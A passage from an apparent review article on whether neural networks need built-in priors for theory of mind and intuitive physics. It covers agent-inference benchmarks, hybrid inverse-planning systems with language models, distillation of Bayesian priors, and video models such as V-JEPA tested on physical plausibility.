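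The shortcut is a crude version of the expectation that agents act efficiently, since avoiding the harder obstacle saves effort. The first networks tested on BIB used a similar shortcut when they predicted that agents would go to the nearer object.

The same shortcut probably explains why ToMnet-G did better with a whole scenario missing than with only one type missing, although a missing scenario seems the harder test. Most of the difference comes from the cost-reward trials, where its score rose from .48 to .75. The .75 averages .95 on trials with a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object and .55 on trials without one. A network that had learned from the preference trials to avoid the harder obstacle would produce this pattern without representing how much an agent values each object.

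Other failures had more to do with physics than with psychology. Some efficiency trials show an agent going straight through a wall. When ToMnet-G was trained only on the other types of efficiency trial, it scored .05 on these, so it nearly always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than the path that avoided it. BIPaCK scored 1.0, helped by a physics engine in which walls are solid. ToMnet-G's score rose to .85 when it was trained on the other three scenarios instead, so a network can learn from suitable examples that walls are solid.

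A model with a built-in planner still has to learn from data how much effort agents associate with different movements. BIPaCK's estimates from training were wrong, and it did worst when a wall was low enough to jump over, because it predicted that the agent would go around. Observing the particular agent helped correct these estimates, and without that step its accuracy would have fallen by a further 10 to 15%.

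### What the two planners had besides rationality

BIPaCK and ToMnet-G received the same descriptions of each scene, so ground-truth information cannot explain the gap in their results. But the models differ in at least three ways: BIPaCK has a planner, a physics engine, and an assumption that all goals are objects, which Shu and colleagues call "a built-in inductive bias". The experiment does not test these differences separately. A fairer test of the rational-agent prior would keep the physics engine and the object goals and remove only the assumption that agents seek reward at low cost.

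Shu and colleagues wrote that to do as well as people on these tests, a model "must acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan". They thought training from scratch on AGENT alone would not be enough, and suggested that a network could get the missing knowledge either from its architecture or from more data. They proposed first training networks on a wider variety of physical scenes. So although Spelke is a co-author, the paper leaves open whether designers have to build in the prior.

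A planner also does well when its assumptions match the process that generated the behaviour. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations by nearly the shortest route, and compared two observers. One was an inverse planner whose formula closely matches how the simulated pedestrians move. The other was a neural network trained on 2,040 walks labelled with what each pedestrian wanted and believed.

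Halfway through a walk, the planner identified the right destination 34.8% of the time and the network 36.3%. By the end, the planner's accuracy was 93.1% and the network's 55.6%. Part of the final gap comes from the network's design, which averages over the whole path and so dilutes the information in the last step. Doering and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the planner's built-in information about how the pedestrians move. They therefore treat the planner as a rough upper limit on what any observer could achieve in this world, and warn that such methods can become less accurate when real behaviour breaks their assumptions.

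The planner and the videos matched less closely in AGENT. Its designers moved the agents along hand-chosen waypoints and used a different physics engine from BIPaCK's, so BIPaCK was not running the same program that made the videos. But it was still built on the same idea of a sensible agent that the animators used. Neither BIB nor AGENT tests these planners on real people, whose reasons for taking a detour may not appear in the scene.

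Both research groups acknowledge drawbacks to building models this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that someone has to write down how the environment works and how agents behave in it, which gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene, which may not be available outside a simulation.

### Using language models to write the hypotheses

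Large language models can reduce this work because they can generate guesses about what a person might want or believe in almost any situation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses them to produce the possible mental states and the formulas for how likely each one makes the person's actions. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to weigh these possibilities against what the person did. On a task based on earlier inverse-planning research, this method came close to the best possible answers. It also worked with small language models that usually do badly at such tasks.

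Two earlier hybrids from 2024, *BIP-ALM* and *LIMP*, combine a language model with inverse planning in simulated homes. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), both assume that people's goals and beliefs concern where objects are, and BIP-ALM's designers also specified its variables by hand. Such built-in structure can lower accuracy on other kinds of problems. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested both systems on five theory-of-mind benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model. BIP-ALM averaged 42% and LIMP 49%, while GPT-4o on its own averaged 63%.

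Zhang and colleagues' own system, AutoToM, builds a new model for each question. In one example, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. Asked what Noor thinks is in the jug, AutoToM first extracts the events from the story. The language model then proposes which mental states matter, suggests a few possibilities for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is given a certain goal and belief. A program combines these estimates by the rules of probability. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier moment in the story to the model. Its first model gave even odds, and the revised model gave a 90% probability that Noor still believed the jug held oat milk.

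AutoToM averaged 82% on the five benchmarks, 19 points more than GPT-4o alone. The best of the reasoning models tested, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 74%. In a simulated home, a helper that used AutoToM to guess what someone was trying to do sped up that person's work by 27.7%. Using GPT-4o's guesses sped it up by 6.8%, hardly more than using random guesses (6.3%).

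AutoToM has no hand-written planner. Its language model learned from text to expect people to act sensibly. Zhang and colleagues built in a method of inference, a set of possible mental states, and the usual causal links between those states. So a system can benefit from built-in structure even if it learned to expect efficient action. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) divides the work similarly for a robot that helps a person build something. For each design the person might have in mind, the language model predicts what they would do, then judges how well that prediction fits what they did.

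### Keeping the planner but automating the rest

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a different hybrid with a rational planner much like HBToM's. A model that handles both images and text reads the instructions for a game or story and writes a description of the rules, the agent's possible goals and the positions of everything in the scene. An inverse planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then does the inference. Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum worked on both HBToM and LIRAS.

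One set of tests shows why it helps to write the rules afresh. An agent in a maze collects keys to open doors that block the way to gems. In one maze, people who thought each key opened only one door judged from the agent's first steps that it was probably after gem B. When told that keys were reusable, they judged gems A and B about equally likely, because one key would now open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS's estimates shifted in the same way. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no planner, showed nearly the reverse pattern, rating A and B about equally likely when each key opened only one door. When keys were reusable, it rated B more likely, as did the other language models without a planner.

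Ying and colleagues also tested what the planner contributed. They kept LIRAS's descriptions but used the language model instead of the planner to draw the conclusions. In one task, people watched a student walk around a campus and judged the student's beliefs about where the food trucks were. The full system's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, compared with 0.03 without the planner.

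This comparison separates the planner from the description of the world, which the tests of HBToM and BIPaCK did not. But it removes both the assumption of rationality and the exact calculation of probabilities, so it cannot show which matters more. It also used a fairly weak language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without a planner, the much stronger o3 came closer than LIRAS to people's judgements of how difficult an astronaut found different terrain (0.80 against 0.75). It was also slightly ahead in the mazes with two players (0.81 against 0.78), though LIRAS did better on most tasks.

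LIRAS removes much of the hand-engineering, but not all. Nobody has to code the rules of each new game, but Ying and colleagues still supplied the assumption of Boltzmann rationality, a tutorial for the language model with a worked example, a list of the agent's possible actions, and the size of the grid. LIRAS processes a picture one grid square at a time and cannot yet handle continuous space. It sometimes makes mistakes when writing the rules, so it retries until its program runs.

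AutoToM needs less preparation but works only from text, so it needs a written description of any video. When Ying and colleagues tried it on their mazes and campus scenes, it did not work because the language models they used could not describe the pictures accurately enough. AutoToM can also overlook a relevant mental state.

The advantage of these hybrids depends on the language model they are compared with. When an agent could see its whole surroundings, the reasoning model o3-mini-high matched people's guesses about the agent's goal better than AutoToM did (correlations of 0.97 and 0.93). When people had to judge what an agent with a limited view believed, the correlation was 0.03 for o3-mini-high and 0.73 for AutoToM. These comparisons used language models from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gaps may now be smaller.

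## Experiments that add a prior to a learning network

BIPaCK and ToMnet-G differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much any one assumption helps. A more direct method is to train the same network with and without a prior, keeping everything else the same. If the version with the prior needs fewer examples, the difference is the number of examples the prior saves. If the version without it catches up when given more examples, data can replace the prior. Researchers have tried this with parts of the rational-agent prior and with priors about other things, such as how people gamble and what rules a language can have.

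### A label for animate actors

Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman ran experiments of this kind in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). Their networks see still frames made from icons. An actor, such as a girl or a suitcase, starts below two objects and goes to one of them. The objects then swap places, and the network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right. The researchers based the correct answers on Woodward's findings, so animate actors go to the object they chose before and inanimate actors return to the same side.

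Both networks used the same two pretrained models, one to list what each frame contains and one to predict the next move from those lists. The only difference was an extra word in the labelled network's lists, which had "cake, bag, animate girl" where the unlabelled network's had "cake, bag, girl". The labelled network had to learn from the examples what "animate" implied. The pretrained models might already have learned the word's meaning from text, but Treger and Ullman got similar results when they replaced the words with strings of zeros and ones.

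The table shows each network's average accuracy over 15 runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Training examples | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, new objects | 320 | 100% | about 80% |
| Familiar actors, new objects | 1,280 | 100% | 87% |
| New actors | 640, then 640 more | 100% | 65% |
| Familiar actors, scene turned upside down | 640, then 640 more | nearly 100% | 68% |
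| New actors, scene turned upside down | 640, then 640 more | nearly 100% | 63% |

In the first two tests, a network without the label can still do well by memorising how each actor behaves, but this doesn't help with an actor it has never seen. For the later tests, the researchers therefore added frames showing what the same actor did after an earlier swap. In principle, one such example is enough to work out which kind of actor it is. The network without the label made little use of these frames, reaching only 75% even with familiar actors and the same amount of training.

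The labelled network also carried over more of what it had learned when the scene turned upside down. Its performance started well above its initial level from the first round of training, while the unlabelled network started at about the same level as it had the first time.

### What the label gives away

The obvious objection is that the label gives the network the information that the actor is or isn't animate. Once the objects have swapped, the correct side depends only on that and on which side the actor went to before. A network with no notion of a goal could get every trial right by learning to predict the other side for actors with one marker and the same side for actors with the other. The labels "red" and "blue" would have worked just as well, provided they sorted the actors in the same way.

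This objection applies even more strongly to a further experiment. Each actor had a favourite object, and the labelled network received a description that named it, such as "girl with goal cake". The network still had to learn that actors go to the named object, but after that it only had to locate the object. It soon reached 100%, while the network without the label reached 82%.

In their decomposition experiment, Treger and Ullman revealed the actor's type less directly. They added two frames to the start of each sequence, in which animate actors moved on their own and inanimate ones stayed still, so both networks could work out the type from the pictures. One network learned to classify actors from 320 examples, then learned to predict their behaviour from another 640, and was nearly perfect. The other had to learn the whole task at once and scored about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with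 twice as many, and 85% with the largest training set.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The network that learned the concept first needed 960 examples in all, while the unaided network was still wrong about a quarter of the time after 1,280. But the unaided network kept improving as its data grew, with no sign that it had reached its limit. More data slowly made up for the missing concept, though it is unclear whether it could ever have done so completely.

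The researchers also gave the first network information that was not in the pictures. They decided it should learn to tell animate actors from inanimate ones before anything else, and during that first stage they told it which actors were animate. This builds in much less than a theory of agents would. Treger and Ullman think early concepts help partly because they break a complicated task into simpler ones, and partly because useful concepts are hard to find in a new field. Their experiments fit both explanations but don't distinguish between them.

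Treger and Ullman also found that some large vision-language models could tell animate actors from inanimate ones but mispredicted what the animate ones would do, so having a concept does not guarantee that a learner will use it. The experiments also tested only one half of the rational-agent prior, the expectation that agents have goals. The scenes had no obstacles, so the experiments did not test how much data an expectation of efficiency would save.

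### A bias that produces its own labels

Nobody labels actors for an infant, so a built-in bias would be more useful if it could identify examples without labels. The hand-learning system that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman described in 2012 does this by detecting moments of contact. It divides each video frame into small squares and looks for a sequence in which a square is still for two seconds, something moves in and out within a second, and the square then stays still but looks different. The researchers call this a "mover" event, and the program can detect it without a concept of an object.

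About 65% of the image patches that the system selected in this way contained hands, compared with 17% of patches selected by motion in general. Three other methods selected eye-catching regions, likely objects, or features typical of images of people, and for each of them less than 2% of patches contained hands.

The system trained a hand detector on the mover patches. At first, 97% of what the detector picked out were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly ones that were grasping. The system then followed those hands for up to two seconds, which showed it the same hands in other positions. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the face and arms. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on hands that people had marked in the same videos. The whole process used about 65 minutes of video.

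The system learned about gaze by pairing an image of the person's face with the direction of each contact. It was nearly as accurate on people it had not seen before as two adults judging the same images.

Besides the mover detector, the system had a built-in ability to track a moving patch, a working face detector, and a method for linking hands to faces through other body parts. The researchers leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early on. They conclude that a complex concept may be neither innate nor learned unaided, because a simple bias can guide a learner towards it.

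One of their comparisons bears on Woodward's view that infants understand other people's actions through their own. The researchers trained a detector on video of two adults' own hands, filmed from near the head. When it was used to find other people's hands as they handled objects, at most 5% of its detections were correct. Longer recordings of the same kind made little difference, so in this case the problem was the kind of data rather than the amount. The test covers only what one's own hands look like, whereas Woodward's infants could also feel what they were doing and whether it worked.

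### Pretraining on a theory of human choice

A designer can also put a prior into a network by training it on made-up data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* for choices between gambles, such as choosing between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100. Most people take the sure $0, although both options are worth the same on average.

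The researchers started with BEAST, a psychological model. It assumes that people estimate what each gamble is worth on average but are also swayed by four other tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They used BEAST to predict what people would choose in roughly 100,000 invented problems and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the network further (*fine-tuned* it) on a much smaller set of real choices.

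One benchmark, from a 2015 competition, has only 90 problems, 30 of them for testing. An ordinary network trained on the raw data had an average squared error of 0.0739 on it, and the theory BEAST had an error of 0.0099. The network that started from BEAST and then learned from people had the lowest error of the three, 0.0053.

Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 human choices on 13,006 problems to test whether the advantage would persist with more data. They trained the same kind of network on increasing shares of these data, with and without the BEAST pretraining.

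| Share of training data | Reduction in error from the prior |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% (about 10,400 problems) | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, the prior cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. The errors were nearly equal with all the data (0.00945 and 0.00947), though the pretrained network reached that level after fewer passes through the data.

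This is the clearest case of data replacing a prior, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. But replacing the prior took a quarter of a million judgements on one narrow kind of choice, in which people could read the payoffs and usually the odds on the screen. A machine watching one person for an afternoon would have an amount of data much closer to that in the top row of the table.

The experiment also measured only how well the network predicted choices. No number of choices could reveal a negative β, so an assumption that matters only for inferring what people value would not become less important with more data.

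### When the prior is partly wrong

BEAST was built to describe how people depart from rationality. A prior that instead assumes people reason well will sometimes be wrong about them, and fine-tuning can correct some of these errors. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained networks to imitate Bayesian models of how people learn concepts, then fine-tuned them on human answers. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with only one of the two stages.

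In one task, people saw a few numbers that a hidden program had produced and judged which other numbers it might produce. On sets of numbers the networks had not trained on, the network with both stages had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.65 for the network with only the Bayesian stage and 0.54 for the one with only the human data. The human data covered 178 sets of numbers. In a task about logical rules, the correlations were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.57, so there the human data added little once the network had the prior.

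In the number task, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6" when given 66 and 78, but people were more inclined to think of even numbers. The network had learned the Bayesian model's assumptions almost exactly (a correlation of 0.997 on new sets), but fine-tuning on the human data removed some of them, and the network then gave more weight to even numbers.

A network may not be necessary for this. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang also gave the Bayesian model itself more than 500,000 adjustable numbers and fine-tuned it, and they got about four fifths of the improvement. Most Bayesian models are too unwieldy to adjust this way, which is the practical reason for copying them into a network first.

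### Distilling a prior through meta-learning

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) wanted to transfer a Bayesian model's way of learning to a neural network, whereas the network in the gambling study learned a theory's predictions. They used artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their Bayesian model assigns higher probability to languages with shorter rules.

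The researchers drew 25,000 languages from a Bayesian model and used meta-learning to pass the model's preference on to a network. For each language, a copy of the network studied some strings and was tested on others. The researchers then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would have learned that language better. A network with the same design but random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to learn a new language. The network with the distilled prior needed about as many as the Bayesian model.

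McCoy and Griffiths checked which preference they had transferred by leaving features out of the practice languages. A network that had practised only on languages without repetition did worse on new languages that required repetition. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same approach to learning concepts from a few examples.

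Networks with and without the distilled prior then learned English from 8.6 million words spoken by parents to their children. They were compared on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict. With all the data, the prior reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. The 2023 version of the paper reports larger gains with less data, such as a drop from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text.

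In large networks, however, the gain was small with very little English, and larger with half the text (23.4 to 22.7) than with all of it. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt a prior about ten-letter toy languages to a vocabulary of 17,000 words, and that a bigger network needs more. Likewise, a prior about circles on a grid might be of little use with real people until the network has been trained on enough data about them.

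### A prior or a good starting point

Some researchers doubt that meta-learning gives a network a prior at all. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout learning, whereas McCoy and Griffiths' network only starts from good initial weights, and nothing keeps it near them. The original experiments stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the strings. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorised its training strings and got worse at predicting new ones.

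They also tested whether the network had learned the rule behind a language in which every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths' measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could not end a string in the right place after more than 38 As, and with 100,000 training strings the limit was only 45. A Bayesian learner that has found the rule can do this for strings of any length. The network improved more with extra data on a similar language with three letters, where its limit rose from 21 to 82.

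Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, attribute the original gains to reusable parts that the network acquires, and argue that a preference for simple rules contributes little. They found that training a network on a single language could help it as much as training it on 5,000, if that language required something useful such as counting.

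A network trained on simulated planners to give it the rational-agent prior might learn only a routine for measuring path length. That routine could help it learn quickly about efficient agents without making it expect a new agent to be efficient. Testing the network after a few examples would not show whether it had learned the prior or only the routine. A better test would be to have it predict the behavior of an agent it has never seen act, in a scene larger than any it trained on.

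A good starting point can still count as a rational-agent prior, but Well and colleagues' results suggest that such a prior may not last. Spelke and Gopnik have a similar disagreement about whether children's starting assumptions last. Designers have some control over whether a network's prior lasts. Bourgin and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their network at a thousandth of its original learning rate so that the human data would adjust what it had learned from BEAST without erasing it.

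## Networks trained on natural video

The core knowledge hypothesis covers objects as well as agents, and the claim that machines need such knowledge built in has been tested most directly on objects. Researchers train networks on video and then check whether the networks predict physically impossible events less accurately than possible ones.

### A network that starts with objects

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, gave a DeepMind network called PLATO information about which pixels in each frame belonged to which object, and which object was which from one frame to the next. PLATO compressed each object into a list of 16 numbers and learned to predict how these lists would change as the objects moved and interacted. The researchers did not build in the knowledge that objects are solid or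 that they still exist when hidden.

A "flat" comparison network compressed the whole scene into a list of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO had for eight objects. Both networks learned from 300,000 computer-generated videos of things rolling, falling and colliding. The researchers made the impossible test videos by splicing together possible ones, so that every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames also appeared in a possible video. A network therefore could not pass by detecting an odd frame or a sudden jump.

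| What the test videos violate | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the flat network learned nothing useful about the last three principles. PLATO showed clear effects after only 50,000 videos, or about 28 hours. It showed none without training, so the object labels alone did not produce the expectations.

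Piloto and colleagues suggest that dividing a scene into objects helps a network generalise to events unlike those in training. In preliminary work with training videos closer to the tests, the gap between the flat network and PLATO was smaller. The prior about gambling in Bourgin and colleagues' study was likewise most useful when data were scarce. But PLATO's labels contained information that an infant has to extract from what it sees. The experiment shows that representing objects separately helps, but not whether a network could learn to do so.

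### V-JEPA

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network trained without such labels. V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), developed at Meta, learns by filling in gaps in ordinary videos. An encoder turns the visible regions of a video into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor uses these to predict the representation of the hidden regions. Because V-JEPA does not have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

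The researchers gave the trained network the start of a clip and measured how far its prediction was from what came next. They compared this error for pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that a variant of V-JEPA with a simpler training method did about as well as V-JEPA.

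The kind of video used to train V-JEPA mattered more than its variety. A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys, although training repeated them until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage. A version trained only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

V-JEPA also failed on several properties. Garrido and colleagues found that a smaller version was no better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had changed colour, that one object had passed through another, or that objects had collided in an impossible way. It did well on gravity in GRASP but not in InfLevel, which requires the network to remember something from earlier in the video. The researchers think that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos, and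 that the network's memory of three or four seconds is too short.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. V-JEPA still has inductive biases, since its designers chose to have it predict representations and to hide the same region of the picture for a whole clip during training. But neither choice builds in knowledge specific to objects. The result is good evidence against the claim that machines need built-in object knowledge to form *any* expectations about physics, though it is less clear how much V-JEPA had learned.

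### Whether prediction error measures surprise

Several of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on the old benchmark to 54% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 58%, while people scored 96%.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They showed it a moving ball, hid the strip the ball was moving along, and compared the network's prediction for the strip with representations of the strip with and without the ball. When the ball disappeared, one version's predictions were closer to the representation with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of the scenes. By contrast, infants expect hidden objects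 to persist by the time they are five months old.

When the ball was in a closed box, the encoder kept enough information to show that the ball was inside, but the predictor did not use it. Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial videos of balls entering boxes. The share of scenes in which it predicted a ball inside the box rose from 5% to 100%. Its score on the original IntPhys also rose, from 84% to 93%, but similar training without boxes raised it too. A high score on the benchmark therefore did not reliably show that the network expected hidden objects to persist.

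Further training on natural video let the network keep representing a hidden ball for more than a second, so a network trained to predict representations can learn object permanence. Garrido and colleagues had found that the choice of which parts of training videos to hide made little difference to IntPhys scores, but here it determined whether the network predicted that the ball would keep moving or stay where it was last seen.

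Prediction error can also depend more on how something moves than on whether the movement is possible. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap. On average, the network's error was higher for stopping in both cases. Over the gap, this meant more error for the impossible outcome, as if the network understood physics, but on the platform it meant more error for the normal one.

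Networks may contain more physical information than their prediction errors reveal. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to distinguish possible from impossible events using the internal states of several networks. The best result on IntPhys 2 came from VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels. Its classifier ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones in 74% of scenes, compared with one in six for guessing. In a similar study, *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) reached 81% accuracy with a network that generates videos and 71% with a version of V-JEPA 2.

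These results suggest that networks can learn about physics from video without predicting representations. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of impossible events, so the results show only that the network contains information about physics, not that it expects objects to obey physical laws.

### Learning from what children see

V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, far more than any child could watch. Since 2020, researchers have had a more realistic source, SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Emin Orhan and colleagues used these recordings to show that general-purpose networks can learn useful representations of objects from video recorded from a child's viewpoint.

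Physics proved harder to learn. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, where it scored 50%, the same as guessing. V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% in their tests. Since neither network did well, comparing them gives little evidence about whether children's experience is good training data. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may also need information about the child's own movements. Woodward makes a similar argument about how infants come to understand other people's actions.

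Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had more success with a different design. Their network is given one full frame of a video and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the fragments of the second mainly show what has moved. The researchers trained one version, BabyZWM, on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children. This is about as long as the three-month-olds in Liu and colleagues' reaching experiments had been awake, although the children who wore the cameras were older, between five months and five years.

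BabyZWM can do several tasks without labelled examples. To find an object, a short program shifts one small patch of the picture and checks which other parts the network predicts will move with it. BabyZWM found objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels, and it picked the more distant of two points with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child was nearly as good on most tasks.

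On the researchers' own physics test, BabyZWM scored close to 100% in most categories, such as predicting what happens to an object when a hand moves its support. V-JEPA 2 did equally well after its usual training but not when trained on the children's videos. The test was fairly easy, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. It covered only a fraction of a second and did not check whether the network expects hidden objects to persist.

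Aw and colleagues call their approach "architectural nativism". They build in the network's design and the programs that extract answers from it, while the network learns the content from video. The program that finds objects does include some content, because it defines an object as whatever moves together. The researchers agree with Sutton that general learning is enough when data are plentiful, but they think built-in structure helps when data are limited. Such structure could come from evolution or an automated search. Their comparison with V-JEPA 2 supports this view, because the two networks differed most when both learned only from children's videos.

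### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Controlled rearing allows a closer comparison than head cameras, because they capture only part of what a child sees. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone. For the first week, the only object in each chick's enclosure was a virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks recognised this object from 11 new ranges of angles, spending more time near it than near an unfamiliar object.

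In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) recreated the enclosures in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around them to collect images. Networks trained only on these images also learned to recognise the object from new angles. Those that learned from the order of the images tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks.

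Some of these networks were convolutional, meaning their wiring treats neighbouring pixels as related. Transformers lack this bias, and many researchers expected them to need much more data. But Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that transformers could match the chicks after training on 80,000 images from one enclosure. Convolutional networks did better still, perhaps because of their built-in bias. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal's visual system processes about 430,000 images in its first day, so even a chick with one object to look at has plenty of data.

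The networks had an advantage over the chicks in the main tests, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network using labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier learned from a single range, and they beat chance with no labels at all.

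These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn to recognise objects from very limited experience without built-in knowledge of objects, but they do not show that it can learn how objects behave. Chicks raised with a single object can also remember an object that has moved out of view. V-JEPA 2 often failed to do this, even after training on far more visual input.

The group has also questioned whether abilities present at birth must have developed without learning. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated waves of this kind. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, as in the visual systems of newborn animals. Experience before birth could explain some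 of what newborns can do. It is less likely to explain an expectation that agents act efficiently, because the waves contain no goals or obstacles. If a newborn passed a test of that expectation, it would still be strong evidence of innate knowledge.

### From objects to agents

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether a self-supervised network trained on natural video attributes goals to people or expects them to act efficiently. The video transformer that Hein and Diepold tested on BIB was trained on the benchmark's grid-world videos. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a network trained on natural video is used to anticipate people's next actions, but a network could do this by learning which actions usually follow others. Someone who has watched enough cooking videos can predict that a person who picks up an onion will reach for a knife, without considering what that person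 wants.

The results with objects only partly indicate what such a test would find. All solid objects resist being passed through, so a network can learn this from every object it sees and apply it to the next one, but preferences differ between agents. Even if most people reach for the cake, an observer has to watch a particular person to learn that they prefer fruit, and then remember it. This is why the first networks trained on BIB learned that agents act efficiently but did not learn their preferences.

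Objects and agents differ in degree, since some physical properties are hidden too. An observer may have to learn how heavy a box is by watching someone push it. A network that could do this from video would show part of the ability needed to attribute goals. Aw and colleagues' physics test did not cover this ability.

On this reasoning, a network trained on natural video is more likely to learn to expect efficient action than to infer an individual's preferences. Tutorials contain many examples of people taking sensible routes to what they need. But a route is efficient only in relation to a goal, so a network that merely learned that hands usually move in short, smooth paths would not have fully learned to expect efficient action.

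BabyZWM comes closest to representing agents. Parts of the network consistently follow the hand when predicting how an object will move, which suggests that it treats the hand as a cause. In that test, however, the researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, so it only had to predict what the hand would do to the object, not where the hand was going or why.

Current networks would also have practical difficulties with the tests used on infants. In Woodward's experiment, infants watch several reaches before the toys change places, which takes too long for a network with a memory of three or four seconds. Networks like BabyZWM give a single prediction, which tends to be a blurred average when several outcomes are possible. If a person might reach for either of two toys, the average could be a hand between them, which matches neither goal.

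A test of the efficiency expectation would need care, because Xie and Alanwar found that in films of impossible events, V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of motion rather than the moments people found surprising. A network might have a higher error for a jump than for a straight path because a jump is harder to predict. The control condition from the 1995 circle experiment, in which the rectangle blocked nothing, would help rule this out. A network that expected efficient action would have a higher error for the later jump than for the straight path only if the earlier jumps had cleared an obstacle.

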